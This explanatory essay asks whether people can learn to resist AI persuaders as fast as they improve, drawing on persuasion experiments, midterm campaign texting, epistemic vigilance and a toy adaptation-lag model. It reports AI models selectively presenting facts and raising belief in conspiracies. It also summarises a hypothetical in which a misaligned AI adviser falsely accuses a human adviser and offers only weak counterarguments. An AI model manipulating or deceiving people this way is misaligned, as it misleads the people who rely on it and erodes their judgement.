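# Whether people can learn to resist AI persuaders as fast as the persuaders improve

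## What it means for a population to adapt to a persuader

An AI persuader is a computer program that tries to change what people believe or do by writing or talking to them. Most now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and can hold a conversation on almost any subject. A growing number of American campaigns tried them on voters in the 2026 midterm elections. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, used an AI agent to text voters. The agent worked from instructions and campaign material, and it answered voters who wrote back for as long as they wanted to continue. The campaign then received the whole conversation, with a summary and a score for how closely the voter agreed with Parsi.

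Will people who repeatedly encounter AI persuaders become harder to persuade? If so, will their resistance grow as fast as the persuaders improve?

Scholars disagreed about the power of persuaders long before computers could write. *Persuasion*, a 2009 survey by the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow, cites the journalist Walter Lippmann, who in 1922 saw citizens as largely at the mercy of those who supply their information. It also describes studies from the 1940s and 1950s that followed American voters through presidential campaigns and found that very few switched parties. For decades afterwards, most researchers held that mass communication had "minimal effects", though some later field experiments found clearer effects. Much of that argument was about measurement, and the argument over AI needs a few definitions for the same reason.

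### Persuasive effect

The persuasive effect of a message or conversation is the average shift in belief or attitude that it causes, in percentage points (pp), compared with a control group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured it in experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. They randomly assigned participants either to talk to a language model instructed to persuade them or to have no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after. The persuasive effect is the first group's mean agreement afterwards minus the second group's. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so that this group also spent time talking to a machine.

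An effect of 10 percentage points (pp) on an agreement scale can mean that everyone moved 10 points along the scale, or that one person in ten moved its full length and the rest did not move. When the outcome is a vote or a signature, the same unit measures the share of people who act. In the experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the signing of a real petition by more than 10 pp, but how much a strategy changed attitudes did not predict how much it changed behaviour. A population could therefore become harder to convince without becoming harder to move to action.

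The midterms illustrate why a control group is necessary. Sponsors spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, more than 90 percent of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Some analysts and strategists concluded that the advertisements had not worked. But the same candidates could have lost even if the advertisements had narrowed their losses or made them worse. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* noted that the advertisements may have failed to sway voters, or may only have failed to sway enough of them to change the results. Election returns cannot show which happened. By DellaVigna and Gentzkow's account, a campaign for governor in Texas some years earlier allowed a better test by randomly choosing which television markets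 saw its advertisements early and which saw them late. Researchers compared voters in the two sets of markets and found strong effects on how favourably people viewed the candidates.

Comparison with a control group measures the effect at one moment, usually minutes after the conversation, so only a later follow-up can establish whether it lasted. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed up with participants after one month, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues waited five to ten months, and the effect of AI among the people they reached again had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

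Adaptation is any change in people, social habits or institutions that lowers the effect of a means of persuasion after it appears. It differs from the fading just described, because someone who has forgotten last year's conversation may be just as open to the next one. Evidence of adaptation would be a smaller immediate effect from a fresh conversation with an equally strong persuader. Persuaders also change, which makes results from different years hard to compare. If a new model in 2028 moves people exactly as far as an older model did in 2025, neither the people nor the technology may have changed much, or people may have become more resistant while the newer model became persuasive enough to make up the difference. Running the 2025 model again in 2028, on comparable people and with a new control group, would show which explanation is right.

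### The persuasion rate

Experiments on attitudes usually report the persuasive effect. Studies of votes, purchases and donations in the field often report a persuasion rate instead: the share of people who did not already hold a view, or behave in a given way, and who come round to it through exposure to a message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the standard formula, which in words is

*f* = 100 × (change in outcome ÷ change in share exposed) × 1 ÷ (1 − share already persuaded)

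The changes are measured as differences between a treatment group and a control group. The share already persuaded is the share who would have acted without any message. Where researchers cannot observe it, they use the control group's share instead.

Suppose an AI agent works in one set of towns and stays out of a similar set. Exposure is 40 percentage points higher where the agent works, and the candidate gets 52 percent of the vote there and 50 percent elsewhere. Then *f* = 100 × (0.02 ÷ 0.40) × 1 ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 10 percent. Put another way, out of every 100 voters, 40 talk to the agent, and 20 of those would have backed the candidate anyway. The agent persuades 2 of the other 20, which is also 10 percent.

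Small changes in votes can thus reflect strong persuasion. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing to encourage voting raises turnout by one point, but only 10 percent of the group received it and 80 percent would have voted regardless, so the persuasion rate is 50 percent. The rate is also very sensitive to the estimate of exposure, which is often the number researchers know least well. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of the rhetoric of blame on Twitter and its effect on donations, the rate is 0.94 percent if every Twitter user counts as potentially exposed, but about 9.45 percent if only a tenth of them do.

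Strictly, the persuasion rate is the probability that a person acts after exposure, given that the person would not have acted without it. Jun and Lee (2018) prove in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the usual formula does not, in general, equal that probability for any population, and that its approximate form can even exceed 100 percent. In the mailing example, if turnout had risen by three points instead of one, the formula would have returned 150 percent, which is impossible for a share of people. The error would come from assuming that those who received the mailing were as likely to vote as everybody else.

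They also assume that exposure puts nobody off. This may be wrong for AI persuaders, since some people object to the use of AI itself; Parsi said he had telephoned every voter who expressed concern about his campaign's use of it. In the example of the towns, if the agent had won three new votes among the 20 undecided or opposed and lost one among the 20 supporters, the net gain would still be two and the formula would still give 10 percent, but the true rate among those open to persuasion would be 15 percent. A falling *f* could therefore mean that people had become harder to win over, or that more supporters were being put off.

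The formula can also be rearranged to estimate votes gained, which depend on the persuasion rate, how many people the persuader reaches and how many of them are not already won over. Parsi's campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7 percent, had a conversation with the agent. If half of the 400 already favoured him and the agent persuaded 10 percent of the rest, it gained him 20 votes. Most recipients avoided the agent's arguments, deliberately or not, by never answering.

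### Three kinds of adaptation

One person can learn from experience. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Dallas, told NHPR that he remembered thinking of one AI advertisement "this is so clearly fake", and that he now takes such advertisements as a sign that their makers do not care about the work. To learn this way, a person must either notice a telltale feature at the time or discover later that the advice was wrong, and the learning protects only that person. Leverenz's recollection cannot establish that the advertisement had no effect on him, and a voter who spots a clumsy fake may miss a good one.

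People also learn from each other. A parent who hears from a neighbour about a fraudulent call can hang up on the next one without ever having lost money. Habits can spread through a population this way until nobody remembers where they came from. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), two people described something similar. Josh Justice, who runs a texting company, said that door-to-door canvassing declined as people grew suspicious of strangers who knock. Jessica Alter, whose organisation advises Democratic campaigns on technology, said that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. Neither account includes a controlled measurement, and Justice sells a competing product. We also can't tell from either account whether each household became wary on its own or learned the habit from others. To find out, a researcher would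 have to study people who have not encountered a persuader themselves but live among people who often have.

Institutions and software can help protect people who have not learned to resist persuasion themselves. Campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell voters in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant. Corrections and warning labels from fact-checkers and platforms reduce belief in false stories, though often only modestly, according to the review of earlier research in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). Apple's iOS 26 filters some messages from unknown senders, a change that one texting vendor warned campaigns about in *What's Actually Different About Texting in the 2026 Midterms*.

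A disclosure rule gives voters a reason for caution, so any benefit would appear as a lower persuasion rate, whereas a filter reduces the number of people exposed without changing that rate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid people to take part in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and note that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. An experiment of this design can detect wariness that participants have learned from their own experience or other people's, but not the effect of a spam filter, because the experimenter has already delivered the message. Persuasion could therefore weaken in daily life while the effect in the laboratory stayed the same.

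### Discernment and response bias

A population can lower the effect of a persuader by getting better at telling good claims from bad ones, or by believing less of everything. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two. The first is an improvement in discernment, the ability to tell true from false or human from machine. The second is a change in response bias, the general tendency to believe or disbelieve claims whether or not they are true.

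Counting correct answers mixes up skill at telling true claims from false ones with a bias toward believing or doubting. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* that two people can get the same score when one believes everything and the other believes nothing. The table shows a milder case, with two invented readers who each judge 50 true and 50 false claims. A hit is a true claim that the reader accepts, and a false alarm is a false claim that the reader accepts. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses the same coding, but researchers who study the detection of fakes sometimes reverse it.

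| Reader | Hits (of 50 true claims) | False alarms (of 50 false claims) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Doubting | 25 | 5 | 70 |

The usual measure of discernment, *d′*, is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The trusting reader's rates of 90 and 50 percent give 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and the doubting reader's rates of 50 and 10 percent give 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. Bias, *c*, is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values, which is −0.64 for the trusting reader and +0.64 for the doubting one.

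If a public warning about AI turned the first reader into the second, acceptance of false claims would fall from 25 to 5, and a survey that tested only false claims would record a great success. But acceptance of true claims would also fall, from 45 to 25, and the reader would be no better at telling true claims from false ones. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends study designs that measure how well people discern between true and false content. The problem has arisen in practice with Bad News, an online game meant to train players to recognise the tricks of misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game*, by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, re-analysed experiments on the game with these methods and found that in all but two cases it made players more inclined to call news false without making them better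 at telling true news from false.

People already score above zero on both measures. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations on average. They also leaned towards disbelief, and were better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. Judging claims may be harder in conversation with a persuader than when reading the news. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A participant talking with the AI had to judge about 37 checkable claims while also writing replies.

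## The case that people and societies will adapt

Most optimists about AI persuasion believe that people are already hard to persuade and will become harder to persuade with experience. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier made the general case in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study media and misinformation, have applied it to AI and elections, and the philosopher Dan Williams has defended a similar view. The case draws on evolutionary biology, research into how consumers learn, and field experiments on political advertising. Some of this work applies to AI much better than the rest.

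### Evolved resistance

In papers published in 1978 and 1984, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs asked why animals respond to signals when the sender may be exploiting them. Mercier summarized the argument that grew out of this work in *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, a 2024 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. Senders and receivers must both benefit from communication on average. Otherwise senders would evolve to stop sending signals, or receivers would evolve to ignore them, much as cave animals can lose their sight. Even predators and prey can communicate this way. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. Sick or old gazelles can't do this, so the dogs can rely on the display as a sign that the gazelle would probably outrun them.

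Mercier rejects the view that human history is an arms race between liars and the people they lie to, because it assumes that people started out gullible. Chimpanzees usually ignore a human who points to show them where something is. If the ancestors of humans were similarly suspicious, then people evolved to accept more of what others told them, and this was safe because they became better at checking it. On this view, people who could no longer tell honest messages from dishonest ones would listen less, rather than start to believe everything.

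Natural selection takes many generations, however, and AI persuaders have changed a great deal in a few years. The evolutionary argument can therefore explain why people already have some resistance, but it cannot show that they will develop more of it fast enough. To do so, they would have to learn within their own lives, as some monkeys do. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) cites experiments in which vervet and rhesus monkeys did not act on alarm calls from an individual that had raised a series of false alarms.

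The words "on average" are also a weakness in the argument. Suppose a chatbot gives someone nine pieces of advice worth £10 each and a tenth that costs £40. The person is £50 better off for listening to all ten and has no reason to stop, even if somebody designed the chatbot to give the tenth. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *I'm interviewing the author of Not Born Yesterday* raised the related objection that the argument gives a reason to doubt that others can easily trick people into beliefs that harm them, but a belief can be false without harming the person who holds it. Political beliefs are often like this. A voter who is wrong about the effects of a tariff loses almost nothing by the mistake, because one vote very rarely decides an election.

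### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues applied the same reasoning to human speech. Other people know things that we do not, and in general they are mistaken no more often than we are. The larger risk is that their interests differ from ours, since a speaker who wants a certain effect does best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. Sperber and colleagues call the mental checks that protect listeners epistemic vigilance. These checks work much like the attention of someone walking through a crowd, who trusts the other walkers without much thought but keeps track of where they are going and becomes more alert when somebody behaves oddly.

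In *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Williams described how people check claims. They compare a claim with what they already believe and tend to reject it if the two conflict. They may still accept it if the speaker offers an argument they find convincing, or if they have good reason to trust the speaker. That trust depends on the situation. Williams considers his mother extremely trustworthy, but he would not believe what she told him during a game of poker.

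Some psychologists have claimed that people believe first and check afterwards. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers repeated the procedure with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

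This supports the optimists, but it also suggests that people are vigilant mainly about claims that matter to them. A persuader might then meet the least resistance on something voters care little about, such as an obscure ballot measure, even if it matters a great deal to the campaign.

These checks evolved among people who listened to other people at the speed of human speech. Comparing a claim with existing beliefs helps only when the listener knows something about the subject. Judging the speaker is harder when the speaker is a chatbot, because the interests that matter are those of whoever wrote its instructions, and the user may not know who that was. A chatbot's speed makes both checks harder, and may help explain why participants in the 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues were so poor at sensing when their partner was inaccurate.

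In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that predates ChatGPT, Beth Barnes accepts the evolutionary argument within limits. She doubts that a party people do not trust can easily change their important actions in a short interaction. She is concerned about longer relationships. An assistant might give correct answers for months on matters its user can check, such as practical questions of daily life, and the user might then reasonably turn to it on matters they cannot check. The user would have vetted the source properly and still be open to persuasion by it.

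### Learning what persuaders are up to

The most direct argument that people adapt comes from marketing research. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, a theory of how people cope with attempts to influence them. They argued that people gradually learn who is trying to persuade them, what those persuaders want and which tactics they use. People pick this up from their own dealings with sellers, from talking to others and from public discussion of advertising. Recognising a tactic changes how they interpret it. A customer who sees a compliment as a sales technique, for example, may trust the shop assistant less. Since this knowledge grows and spreads, a tactic that worked on one generation of consumers may fail with the next.

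Stafford (2025) makes the same prediction about AI in *Language models are persuasive*. He observes that participants in persuasion experiments give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt, and that its power to persuade depends on this. If models sacrifice accuracy to persuade, he expects people to learn not to trust them. He points out that writers have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years without gaining the power to persuade anyone of anything.

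People can only learn this way if they find out that a model misled them, and the quality of this ground-truth feedback varies greatly between subjects. Williams compares ideas with umbrellas. Someone who buys an umbrella that breaks at once will not go back to the shop, and may warn others. A person who accepts a claim about politics can hardly ever test it, and can only compare it with the claims of other people, who may also be wrong. We should therefore expect people to learn fastest about fraudulent investments and bad product advice, and slowest about politics.

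Williams adds that other people often have an incentive to expose a fake, and that its audience will then trust the source less. This works well for a video that millions of people see, but less well for a private conversation, which nobody else can expose unless a participant shares it.

Recognising AI-generated content may not be enough to guard against its influence, according to the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?*. Some researchers call this a recognition-behaviour gap. The persuasion knowledge model also works best for tactics that honest speakers seldom need. A buyer who learns to ignore "only two left at this price" loses little. But the chatbots in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues persuaded best when they offered facts and evidence. A person who learned to discount facts and evidence in general would become harder to persuade but also harder to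 inform. In signal detection terms, their response bias would change but their discernment would not improve.

### Why mass persuasion mostly fails

The optimists' best data come from large campaigns. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Kalla and Broockman of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine new experiments on personal contact by the same researchers also averaged zero. In another field experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and produced only small differences in turnout. Commercial advertising also has small effects. A meta-analysis of 751 estimates, covering 1940 to 2004, found a mean short-term elasticity of 0.12, meaning that a company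 that spent 10 percent more on advertising would sell about 1.2 percent more.

The same meta-analysis found that the elasticity had declined over time. Of the optimists' evidence, this comes closest to measuring adaptation, because it compares the effect of one means of persuasion across decades. We would expect a decline if consumers had learned to discount advertisements, but also if each advertisement had faced more competition from others, or if companies had moved towards products that advertising helps less. We cannot separate these explanations using the elasticity alone.

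Simon and Altay attribute the failures partly to what people want. Campaigns that urge people to eat well or stop smoking have little impact compared with changes in the price of food and cigarettes. Mass persuasion does succeed when people trust the source. For example, almost everyone believed the news that Queen Elizabeth II had died. Some researchers have found larger effects for radio and television, but these do not contradict the finding that a typical modern campaign changes few votes.

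The other explanation is that attention is scarce. In response to fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, convincing and personal, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that misinformation is already plentiful and easy to find for people who want it. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would rarely see the new material. Since reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more. Targeted messages still have to reach their targets, and AI does little to reduce the cost of reaching them.

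That calculation covers false stories from unreliable outlets, not a chatbot that arranges true facts to suit a client or one that people consult for their own reasons. In a 2023 footnote, the three authors set aside chatbots that form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, calling this possibility "entirely speculative". By 2025, Simon and Altay listed relationships between people and AI among six common arguments for concern. They also cited a survey in which only 7 percent of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. At that level of use, even a very persuasive chatbot reaches few voters.

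*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that makes the same distinction between reach and power. Its researchers estimated from two survey experiments that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, and that the two were equally persuasive. Traditional methods still scaled more effectively. Most voters were protected because they never started a conversation with a chatbot, and this protection would shrink if people came to discuss politics with chatbots habitually. The quiet elections of 2024, which Simon and Altay also cite, cannot show how strong the persuaders were because, as with the 2026 midterms, there was no control group.

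Some optimists also expect a limit on how persuasive AI can become. Williams told Hear This Idea that persuasion probably has a ceiling, which AI systems would reach fairly quickly, because the hard part is finding good evidence and arguments, which no special trick can replace. He cited early research in which larger models brought diminishing gains, but declined to forecast what a superintelligent system could do. The same research group has since found that AI outperformed expert human persuaders. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 462* that it did so even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses, although the experts could match the AI when researchers placed artificial constraints on it.

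This result weakens the suggestion that any ceiling on persuasion would be low enough to be reassuring, though one may still exist above the level of the best human persuaders. Williams may well be right that evidence and arguments are what persuade people, but a machine that can find and present them faster than any person has partly overcome the difficulty he expected to hold it back. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues instead that AI will persuade far better than humans within our lifetimes and may not be reliably truthful.

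### Persuasion as learning

Vigilance leaves people open to good arguments, and its defenders never claimed that it should do otherwise. Mercier prefers the term "open vigilance" because people check what others say in order to learn from them. When experimenters give people a logical puzzle that most get wrong, and then show them a sound argument for the right answer, they change their minds quite easily. AI persuades largely by giving reasons, so Stafford regards the experiments on AI persuasion as good news about human rationality. Simon and Altay cite a result that supports this reading. Conversations with a language model greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's covert MK Ultra programme.

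If Stafford is right, a population that adapted well would become harder to mislead but would still respond to accurate information as much as before.

Being persuaded counts as learning only if the reasons are true and are a fair sample of the evidence. The reasons are not always true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o also increased belief in conspiracy theories, though much less when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. Simon and Altay concede that language models can choose facts selectively to support dubious positions, and Williams regards selection as the normal way partisan media mislead their audiences.

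Suppose there are 20 studies of a policy, and each had a 70 percent chance of finding a benefit if the policy works and a 30 percent chance if it does not. Ten found a benefit and ten did not, so someone who began with even odds and read all 20 should still be undecided. A persuader accurately describes four of the favourable studies. If the listener takes them for a random sample, each one multiplies the odds by 7/3, and together they raise the probability that the policy works from 50 to about 97 percent. Every claim would pass a fact-check, and the listener's only mistake would be the assumption about how the persuader chose the studies. To avoid it, the listener would need to know the persuader's motive and how easily anyone with that motive could have found four such studies.

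Hearing the other side would also correct the error. Mercier argues in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology* that people's biases make it risky to reason alone, but that in an argument the same biases can produce an efficient division of labour, since each side looks for the reasons that favour it. Courts depend on the same principle. Argyle (2025) writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that in democratic politics the better argument can win only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Stafford expects people to hear opposing arguments without anyone arranging it, because anyone a chatbot persuades in one direction is likely to meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election.

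How well competing persuaders offset each other depends on whether they reach the same person with arguments of similar quality. Hearing from the other side seems to help. In the conspiracy experiments, a corrective conversation reversed the beliefs that GPT-4o had just created. But the researchers arranged that second conversation, and a voter who has finished texting with a campaign's agent would have to find one.

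## The case that AI persuaders will change faster than people learn

Writers who fear AI persuasion accept much of the optimists' evidence. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes thinks people have probably exaggerated the influence of social media, and she counts the small measured effects of canvassing and propaganda among the reasons to doubt her own argument. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expects both the technology and the defences against it to improve gradually, leaving the public somewhat worse at working out what is true. These writers worry that the resistance people developed against human persuaders, who improve slowly and often give themselves away, may work less well against machines.

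Kokotajlo's essay opens with a passage by Wei Dai, a computer engineer. Dai imagines a system that takes any conclusion, including a moral one, and produces the arguments for it that would most convince a target audience. People could then hardly join a discussion without risking that somebody would hijack their values. A commenter called Benquo replied that most people may already live in that world. If they can't trust arguments, they might ignore them and judge only whether the speaker seems friendly, based on signs of group membership that are hard to fake.

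### Short meetings and long relationships

Barnes, who drew heavily on the ideas of the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman, accepts the evolutionary argument only for brief contact with someone the listener has no reason to trust. She thinks friends and partners influence people much more, although good data are scarce. Human persuaders mostly lack the time to become anything like a friend. No campaign can send a well-informed companion to every voter, but a company with a popular chatbot could come close. If people spent enough time with it, the chatbot could change many minds without being more persuasive than a fairly charismatic person.

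The effects of a single conversation fade, but this is less reassuring when people keep talking to an AI over a long period. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) still detected a small effect of AI persuasion after five to ten months, when they no longer detected any effect of the human persuaders. Barnes argues that a persuader can succeed without permanently changing someone's mind in one conversation, by winning their trust as a source of advice so that they come back before the effect wears off.

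Suppose each conversation moves a person 10 points, and 40 percent of the accumulated shift remains a month later, about the share that lasted in the 2025 experiments. Someone who talks to the chatbot once a month would have moved 14 points after the second conversation, and the total would level off at nearly 17. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first. If people learn to resist, later ones will move them less, and a year-long experiment could measure the difference.

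Barnes also estimated the chances that three such persuaders would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan over long periods. She gave 15 percent to a system so persuasive that about half the people who talked to it would trust it above their other sources for the next few days, even after a warning that it might lie. She gave 30 percent each to a companion with roughly the influence of an opinionated partner and to an assistant whose good practical advice earns it trust on other subjects. She called these "very made-up numbers". The estimates also don't cover how quickly people would learn to resist, so someone could accept all three and still side with the optimists.

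### New models may arrive before habits form

People have had thousands of years to learn how other people fail. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) argue that experience and storytelling taught people what to expect, and that laws, social norms and markets developed to limit the damage. AI systems may change so fast that new kinds of failure appear before anyone finds a response.

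People who use a chatbot may notice a habit of phrasing, or a type of question it handles badly, and learn to watch for it. They tell their friends, and the knowledge spreads over months or years. Meanwhile, the company can replace the model for all its users at once with one that may not have the same weakness. The argument depends on the adaptation lag, which is the time it takes people to learn to resist a means of persuasion after it appears. If the lag is longer than the time each model stays in use, people will always be on guard against the previous model.

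Even Barnes's optimistic scenario includes such a contest. People in an authoritarian state work out which questions distinguish bots from humans, so the state retrains the bots and stops people from sharing the questions.

How much it matters that new models replace old ones depends on what people have learned. A trick question that exposes one chatbot may be useless against its successor, but the knowledge that somebody can instruct a chatbot to argue for one side applies to every model. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports this. The researchers warned people that language models in general make honest mistakes, that others can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning mentioned no feature of any particular model, so it would still apply to newer ones. In one study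 the researchers also gave a more specific warning, naming the answer they had instructed the AI to argue for. Voters would seldom know this about a real persuader unless its sponsor had to disclose it.

Researchers can measure whether resistance survives a change of model. They could give one group several weeks of experience with an older persuader, then have both that group and people new to AI persuasion talk to a newer one. Carry-over is the share of the older persuader's effect that learned resistance removes, and keeps removing when a newer persuader takes over. If carry-over is high, it matters much less how often companies replace their models. Some defences do not depend on carry-over, such as a phone filter that blocks texts from unknown senders whichever model wrote them.

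### Nothing to set off suspicion

Even if people had all the time they needed, they would still have to learn what to look for, and Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that there may be little to find. In his account, epistemic vigilance involves checking for reasons to doubt a message, such as hesitation, inconsistency or a selfish motive, and people provisionally accept the message if they find none. A source that shows no such signs can therefore gain acceptance without proving itself reliable.

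Whether a person is fluent or patient is informative, because both take effort. A person who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually studied it, and one who spends an hour on a stranger's problem probably cares about the stranger. A language model is just as fluent when it is wrong, and patience takes it no effort. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The model really is fluent and helpful, but users can infer much less from this than they could with a person.

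Advertisers also lose nothing by making some claims, and people have learned to discount those claims. But everyone knows that an advertiser wants to sell something. An assistant has no visible stake in most of what it tells people, though the company that runs it may have one. People who think they are getting help may never apply what they know about persuasion. Burtell and Woodside point out that the US Federal Trade Commission does not evaluate boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers recognise them as advertising. The same customers might take the boast seriously if it came from a personal assistant they trusted.

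Benquo's fallback of judging speakers by their group membership may fail too. Barnes expects machine learning to be good at faking the right affiliations and showing empathy.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, describes a hypothetical politician with an AI adviser. The politician once dismissed the system's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Later, the system falsely reports that a long-serving human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. When asked for evidence to the contrary, it gives the weakest counterarguments available. The false report looks just like the many true ones before it, so the politician has no reason to check it. Checking everything would be slow, and the post predicts that officials who distrust their AI systems will lose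 out to those who trust them.

That scenario is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes a powerful AI system that works hard to deceive people, in a government that has taken no precautions. Maynard's hypothesis sets deliberate manipulation aside and concerns the more ordinary effects of systems designed to be helpful. It therefore applies better to a general assistant than to a campaign's texting agent, whose messages usually reveal a motive by naming a candidate.

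Maynard answers much of his own argument. He accepts that people learn a large part of their vigilance, and that they could learn to judge AI the way they learned to be sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, though decades would be a long time to wait. He also expects the problem to be smaller when users have been warned that a system may mislead them, know that a decision is important, repeatedly discover the system's errors, know the subject well, or compare its answers with other sources. An election campaign can meet several of these conditions, because each side has a reason to warn voters about the other. Far fewer would apply to a subtle bias in an assistant that people consult about everything.

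Maynard says no one has yet tested the hypothesis directly. He cites research on fluency to support it, including the claim that fluent statements still seem truer after explicit warnings. Judging by its title, however, the study he cites for this claim found that warnings reduce a closely related effect, the tendency to believe repeated statements. A warning could reduce the effect without removing it.

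People may also be able to build resistance without relying on a cue they can name. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model going through training. Afterwards AI persuaded them less, but their self-reported trust in AI and knowledge of it did not account for the change. The paper notes that protection requires discernment as well as resistance. An experiment could test for both by giving some participants a truthful persuader and others a misleading one, then checking whether training reduces persuasion mainly in the second group.

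A different experiment could test whether the missing motive matters by varying only whether participants know who is paying for the chatbot. Telling people that they are talking to a machine might have less effect than naming the funder because, as Burtell and Woodside point out, AI may still persuade people who know what it is.

Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others. An expert programmer might catch every invented function name in an assistant's code but miss how the assistant influences which solutions they consider. Experts also use AI more, though he concedes that this experience could make them better judges of it. An experiment could test whether experts are more or less vulnerable, too.

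### Conversations that nobody else hears

Outsiders can expose misleading claims much more easily in a broadcast than in a private conversation. A chatbot can also give each person a different argument, so one person's experience may not prepare another. A voter who discovers that a chatbot's figures about hospitals were misleading might warn a friend, but the friend may have heard an argument about schools.

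Burtell and Woodside imagine someone messaging a virtual romantic partner after watching a political debate. The chatbot asks what they thought, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. Unlike an attack advertisement, the message can build on everything the person has confided, and nobody else will see it. Burtell and Woodside add that a campaign today persuades some people, who then persuade others. This takes time, and I would add that it gives other people a chance to object. A system that speaks to millions at once could change opinion faster than political institutions could respond.

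## Where the two cases part, written as a race between two speeds

Both sides expect AI persuaders to improve and people to learn something from meeting them. They disagree about how fast each will happen, and about how well what people learn from one persuader protects them against the next. A small model illustrates how these disagreements fit together. It does not come from any study, and all its numbers are hypothetical.

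### The model

Let *P*(*t*) be the persuasive effect, in percentage points, that the best available persuader would have in year *t* on someone with no learned resistance. Suppose it grows by *g* points a year. People develop resistance after a lag of *L* years, so the resistance they have today reflects the persuaders of *L* years ago. It removes a share *c*, the carry-over, of the effect that those persuaders had. The remaining effect is

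*P*(*t*) − *c* × *P*(*t* − *L*)

Because the persuader gained *g* × *L* points during the lag, *P*(*t* − *L*) equals *P*(*t*) − *g* × *L*. The remaining effect is therefore also

(1 − *c*) × *P*(*t*) + *c* × *g* × *L*

The first term is the part of the effect that people never learn to resist, and the second is the part they will learn to resist but haven't yet.

Suppose a persuader now moves an inexperienced person 14 points, this effect grows by 2 points a year, and people take three years to develop resistance. Three years ago the effect was 8 points. If carry-over is complete (*c* = 1), resistance now removes all 8 of those points and 6 remain. If *c* is 0.5, resistance removes 4 and 10 remain. The table follows both cases as the persuader improves for five more years and then stops.

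| Carry-over | Remaining effect now (14 without resistance) | Five years later (24 without resistance) | Three years after improvement stops (still 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (*c* = 1) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Half (*c* = 0.5) | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| None (*c* = 0) | 14 | 24 | 24 |

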